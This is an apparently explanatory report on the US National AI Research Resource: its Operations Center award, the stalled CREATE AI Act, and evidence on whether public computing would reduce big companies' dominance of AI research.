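NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) describes a single award of up to $35 million over up to five years. NSF would review the center's performance after 24 months and might renew the award for another five years. Continued payments depend on NAIRR priorities, the center's performance and the availability of funds. NSF also ruled out using the award to buy or run the main computers researchers use, or to hold competitions for new ones.

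A year later NSF awarded the full $35 million to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, part of the University of California San Diego. It will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the San Diego center will build a single national portal, connect computing and data from different providers, train and support users, and set up a forum for them. It will also take over suitable functions from the pilot, which separately funded teams have been running.

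By then the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with resources over two and a half years, up from more than 400 in its first 18 months. About 500 of them joined in the most recent year, nearly double the earlier pace. The participants came from all 50 states, up from 48. These figures show real demand across the country, though a classroom and a large research project each count as one.

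The Operations Center's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, also tied the center to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NSF's fiscal 2027 request supports Genesis through automated experiments and very large scientific datasets, and the center can help researchers get the computing and data for such work. NSF pays for the center, so its link to Genesis is a shared purpose, but that link may help protect the NAIRR from budget cuts. It could also shift the service toward using AI in other sciences and away from studying AI itself. NSF still lists AI interpretability (understanding how models produce their outputs), security and trust among the NAIRR's goals.

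### Seven million dollars a year

Spread over five years, the award averages $7 million a year, or 1.6 percent of the $442 million a year in the task force's budget. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the award funds an operator and the task force's budget covered a whole national service. The task force assigned 85 percent of its budget to computing, data and other resources, which the Operations Center will not buy.

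The Operating Entity, at $60 million in a normal year, is a fairer comparison. Half of that was for research and development, governance and similar costs. The other half, shown in the last row of the table, was for the work closest to what the Operations Center will do.

| Part of the task force's plan | Cost in a normal year | The center's $7 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole NAIRR (six-year average) | $442 million | 1.6% |
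| Operating Entity | $60 million | 12% |
| Website, linking, training, support and data curation | $30 million | 23% |

The award therefore covers between an eighth and a quarter of what the task force wanted for similar work, and inflation since 2022 makes the real gap somewhat wider. But the pilot is much smaller than the planned NAIRR and needs fewer support staff, and other NSF awards still pay for some of its operations. Seven million dollars a year may well be enough to run a good portal for a service of its present size.

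It would not make that service much larger. The center can help researchers find a free machine and use it well, but the machines still have to come from NSF's other budgets, other agencies or donors. If demand keeps rising at the recent rate and supply does not, a better portal would mostly increase the number of researchers waiting for machines.

### What expires in January 2027

By early September, H.R. 2385 had no recorded action after the June committee vote. Interest in AI legislation was high that month, but much of it concerned safety. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was one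 on electricity costs.

That left the weeks after the election, when Congress often attaches unfinished bills to the yearly defense bill or a spending package. Congress ordered the original NAIRR study this way, through a defense bill. As of December 2026, though, Congress has not passed the CREATE AI Act.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If neither H.R. 2385 nor S. 4441 has become law by then, both will expire, and the 29–0 vote will not carry over. Supporters will have to introduce new bills and start again in committee, as they did in 2025. The Great American AI Act draft would also need to be formally introduced in the new Congress.

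The Operations Center's award will continue because it does not depend on any of these bills. Its first major review is due around September 2028, a few months before the next presidential term begins. Without a law requiring the NAIRR, NSF could decide not to renew the award, or Congress could leave the pilot out of a yearly spending bill. The CREATE AI Act would make it harder for NSF to drop the NAIRR but would do much less to protect the pilot's funding.

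## Would public compute loosen industry's hold on AI research?

Supporters of the NAIRR argue that when a few companies own most of the computing power, those companies decide which questions researchers study, and outsiders cannot properly check their models. There is good evidence that academics have moved away from the largest models. It is less clear that more public GPUs would bring them back, or that a lack of GPUs is what keeps outsiders from checking the companies' models.

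### How far companies have pulled ahead

In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, a 2025 paper for the Computing Research Association, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues expect most resources to go to problems that matter to large technology companies, leaving little attention for ideas that nobody can sell. They add that testing a company's model independently requires access to the advanced systems it runs on, and companies have little reason to give possible competitors that access.

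The most detailed measurements come from Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. They started with a database of about 650 notable models and kept those that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. They left out models notable only for being widely used, because that test would have favored companies. Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, academic labs built about 65 percent in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers built 81 percent in 2022.

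Academics also changed what they worked on. In the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, the academic share of papers fell as authors wrote more about GPUs, scale and other signs of heavy computing. Google released a language model called BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Google influenced the research agenda fairly directly by choosing to release a model that many academics then studied.

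The evidence on outside scrutiny is thinner. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models and found that 81 percent of all-academic teams published their code. They estimated that the rate for all-company teams would be about 32 percentage points lower. Work is harder for outsiders to check without the code, but the result does not show that they missed any particular flaw. Besides compute, the researchers attribute the divide to academia's shortage of specialist engineers and its interest in a wider range of questions, many of which need little computing.

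Companies have kept their lead since then. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that they produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in several countries for *$100K or 100 Days*. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines three out of five or lower. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster. The team recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

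An earlier survey of language-processing researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found a similar pattern. Of the 229 people who gave a number, 62 percent had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people had access to about 86 percent of all the GPUs counted. Employees of large companies had more GPUs than academics. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from an NSF workshop, notes that some academics get access to company clusters through internships and joint projects. Those clusters can have tens of thousands of GPUs, compared with a few hundred in a typical shared campus system. However, the company then has a say in what the academic works on.

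### Whether compute is what academics lack most

Having fewer GPUs than Google is a problem only for people whose research needs them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers about this in mid-2022. It published first results in 2023 and a fuller account, *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues), in 2024.

The survey drew on a list of about 31,000 people in the United States. Most had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and the rest worked in AI jobs at companies. The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together less than 2 percent of the list. About two-thirds of those who completed it worked in academia.

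In the survey, 90 percent of respondents rated specialized talent as very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52 percent said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Academics spent less money on computing than company researchers but reported using about as many GPU-hours. The GPU-hour comparison is weaker than it looks, since an hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one.

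Most respondents (76 percent) had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. The heaviest users worried the most about having enough, and academics among them worried more than anyone else. The Georgetown team concluded that shortages affected a small minority of researchers, mainly those working on very large models.

That minority is probably much larger now, since the survey took place a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt, were the subject of 2 percent of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 and 35 percent in 2024. The Georgetown team also acknowledged a selection effect. Researchers choose projects that suit the compute they have, so someone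 who gave up on large models years ago might truthfully report that compute rarely limits their work.

Later surveys only partly test the Georgetown result. Khandelwal and colleagues found widespread dissatisfaction but did not ask respondents to rank compute against talent or data. Hao and colleagues combined their conference data with a survey of 229 lead authors and found that most projects used one to eight GPUs. A paper's citation count was only modestly related to the number of GPUs used, but more closely related to total computing speed.

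Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, also found a weak link between computing power and citations. They collected 13,921 language-processing papers and measured GPU capacity in the 39 percent that gave enough detail. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by GPU capacity accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the capacity but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. After adjusting for topic and year, papers with ten times the capacity ranked about 3.5 points higher on a 100-point citation ranking.

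So academics can do influential work with little computing, which supports the Georgetown team. But both citation studies count only finished papers, so they miss projects that nobody could afford to start. The case for the NAIRR rests largely on those projects, especially outside tests of large models.

### Whether the money would go to the dominant companies

The sharpest objection to the NAIRR came from critics of big technology companies. In October 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organizations that study technology's effects on society, urged the task force planning the resource to recommend against shared computing altogether.

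The two groups argued that no institution independent of the big technology companies could build and maintain computing at the necessary scale soon, so the government would have to rent it from those companies. Public money would then pay to expand the companies' infrastructure, and researchers would learn to work with the companies' tools, which would make the companies harder to regulate. The groups quoted John Etchemendy, one of the NAIRR's original proponents, who had told *Science* that a government-built supercomputer center would be "obsolete within a few years." The groups wanted the money to go to scholarships, to fields such as law and anthropology, and to giving the public more control over AI.

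The objection had some force, because the task force's plan did let companies compete for the NAIRR's awards.

Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* describes an essay in which Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, compared Big Tech's influence over academic AI to the influence the US military once had over science.

The prediction about renting was partly wrong. All 35 projects in the pilot's first round ran on machines that NSF or the Energy Department supported. Switzerland is another counterexample. Khandelwal and colleagues found that its universities would soon share 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Owning machines can also be cheaper than renting them. They found that a server with eight A100 GPUs cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. If the first figure leaves out electricity and staff, the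 real gap is smaller.

Public ownership does not remove the dependence, though. Taufer and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 80 percent, so a government that avoids Amazon will probably still buy from Nvidia. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study of public computing programs in several countries for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, found that vouchers for commercial clouds risk simply subsidizing the dominant companies. Davies and Vipra group the NAIRR with the UK's publicly funded AI Research Resource as programs that provide AI computing directly. This approach suits AI research, including safety research, but they warn that it can entrench monopolies unless governments take other steps to open up the market.

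The subsidy itself would be small. According to figures from Taufer and colleagues, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more than two-thirds of the $600 billion global cloud market. If the NAIRR spent its entire resources budget of $375 million a year with those three companies, it would add less than a tenth of 1 percent to their cloud business. AI Now and Data & Society had a stronger argument about habits and tools than about money.

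Donated resources raise a different problem. In the pilot, companies gave researchers computing instead of charging the government for it, so the donations are not a public subsidy. But donors can decide what their gifts are for, and some did so from the start, though the subjects they chose were worthwhile. OpenAI, for example, set aside credits for safety research, and Anthropic limited its offer to climate research. A researcher who uses OpenAI's credits to look for faults in OpenAI's models also depends on the company she is examining.

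Donors can also stop giving. Nvidia's pledge covered two years, and a lab that builds its work around one company's cloud may have to pay for it when its credits run out. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to AI, including the NAIRR pilot and six run by AI companies. Six of the ten did not state how long access would last, which makes it hard for a professor to plan a four-year doctoral project around them.

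### What the planned budget could and could not do

The task force's six-year plan averages about $442 million a year. Taufer and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4, which came out in 2023. A year of the NAIRR's budget would pay for about four such models, with nothing left for other researchers.

The gap would also grow. Allen and Taufer report that the compute used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, it would rise about 28-fold in the two years between the NAIRR's planned purchases of new machines. GPUs would improve too, but not nearly as fast.

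More efficient training methods offer some hope, though companies can use them too. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short test runs that better software settings could cut the computing needed to train Pythia-1B, an openly documented language model with a billion parameters, to about a third of what its developers used. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) argues that growing demand would probably cancel out any savings, and that efficient models like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek don't necessarily weaken the big companies' advantage.

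The table compares Khandelwal and colleagues' estimates with the task force's plan, under which 150,000 people could each get 1,000 hours a year on a machine with four GPUs. The table assumes those GPUs would be A100s.

| Model to train | Days on four A100s | Machine hours | Share of one user's 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 12 | 288 | 29% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 18 | 432 | 43% |
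| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 71 | 1,704 | 170% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 170 | 4,080 | 408% |
| GPT-3 scale, 175 billion (task force) | – | 625,000 | 62,500% |

An ordinary user could therefore train a small model from scratch and run controlled experiments on it. A few users could pool their hours to train a medium-sized one. Training a model that could compete with those of the leading companies would take the service away from thousands of other users.

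Most academic work does not involve training large models from scratch. In Hao and colleagues' sample, only 13 percent of foundation-model papers focused on that stage, and the others mostly adapted or tested existing models. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, and the median project in their survey lasted 123 days. If every project ran four GPUs day and night for that long, the NAIRR at full size could still support at least 47,000 projects a year, far more than the 5,889 foundation-model papers the researchers found at eight conferences over three years. The planned NAIRR would be too small to challenge the companies at training large models, but it could change what ordinary academics can attempt.

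Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute to go first to work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability, safety and security, and models for diseases or languages with little commercial value. Researchers can do much of this work on models whose parameters are public, but to study a closed model they also need the company's permission, however many GPUs they have. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest "structured access," in which a company lets outsiders study a model under agreed limits, and they think the NAIRR could set common rules for it. If companies agreed to such rules, they might help outside scrutiny more than the same effort put into buying machines.

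The NAIRR could also train students, but many of them would then work for the companies. Taufer and colleagues report that 71 percent of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2022, up from 41 percent in 2011. Better university computers may do little to change that. CSET reported that most academics in the Georgetown survey did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, which casts doubt on the American Action Forum's hope that the NAIRR would help universities keep their researchers.

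### Who would get the computing time

Public computing could loosen the companies' hold on AI research without helping most universities. Allen and Taufer found that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the official category for the most research-intensive ones, made up about 71 percent of users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate the pilot, and some of the imbalance is natural, since R1 universities employ a large share of the people who do this kind of work. But the NAIRR's supporters have promised to extend access beyond those universities.

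Gelles and colleagues worried that a general offer of compute could widen existing gaps. People who already use a lot of it are the most eager for more, and they know how to apply. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* points out that smaller institutions also tend to be short of AI expertise. A free GPU is therefore less useful to them.

Researchers who win an award may also have trouble using it. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, found only three hidden requirements across ten access programs, fewer than she had expected. But after she won a 25-person workspace from an AI company, her university required a review, as it did even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after requesting the review, she had received only an automated ticket. This is a single, self-reported case, but a university with a settled approval process would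 probably have handled the request faster. Seven of the ten programs reported no measure of whether people used their awards or what came of them. Lavinda suggests that programs track how many awards lead to actual use and how long that takes.

Money to pay people may matter even more than computing. NSF made about 20 percent fewer new grants in fiscal 2025, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent, according to Allen and Taufer. A professor who loses a grant may be unable to pay anyone to use the pilot's free machines. When the Georgetown team asked researchers what the government could usefully provide, 268 chose computing and 325 chose grants.
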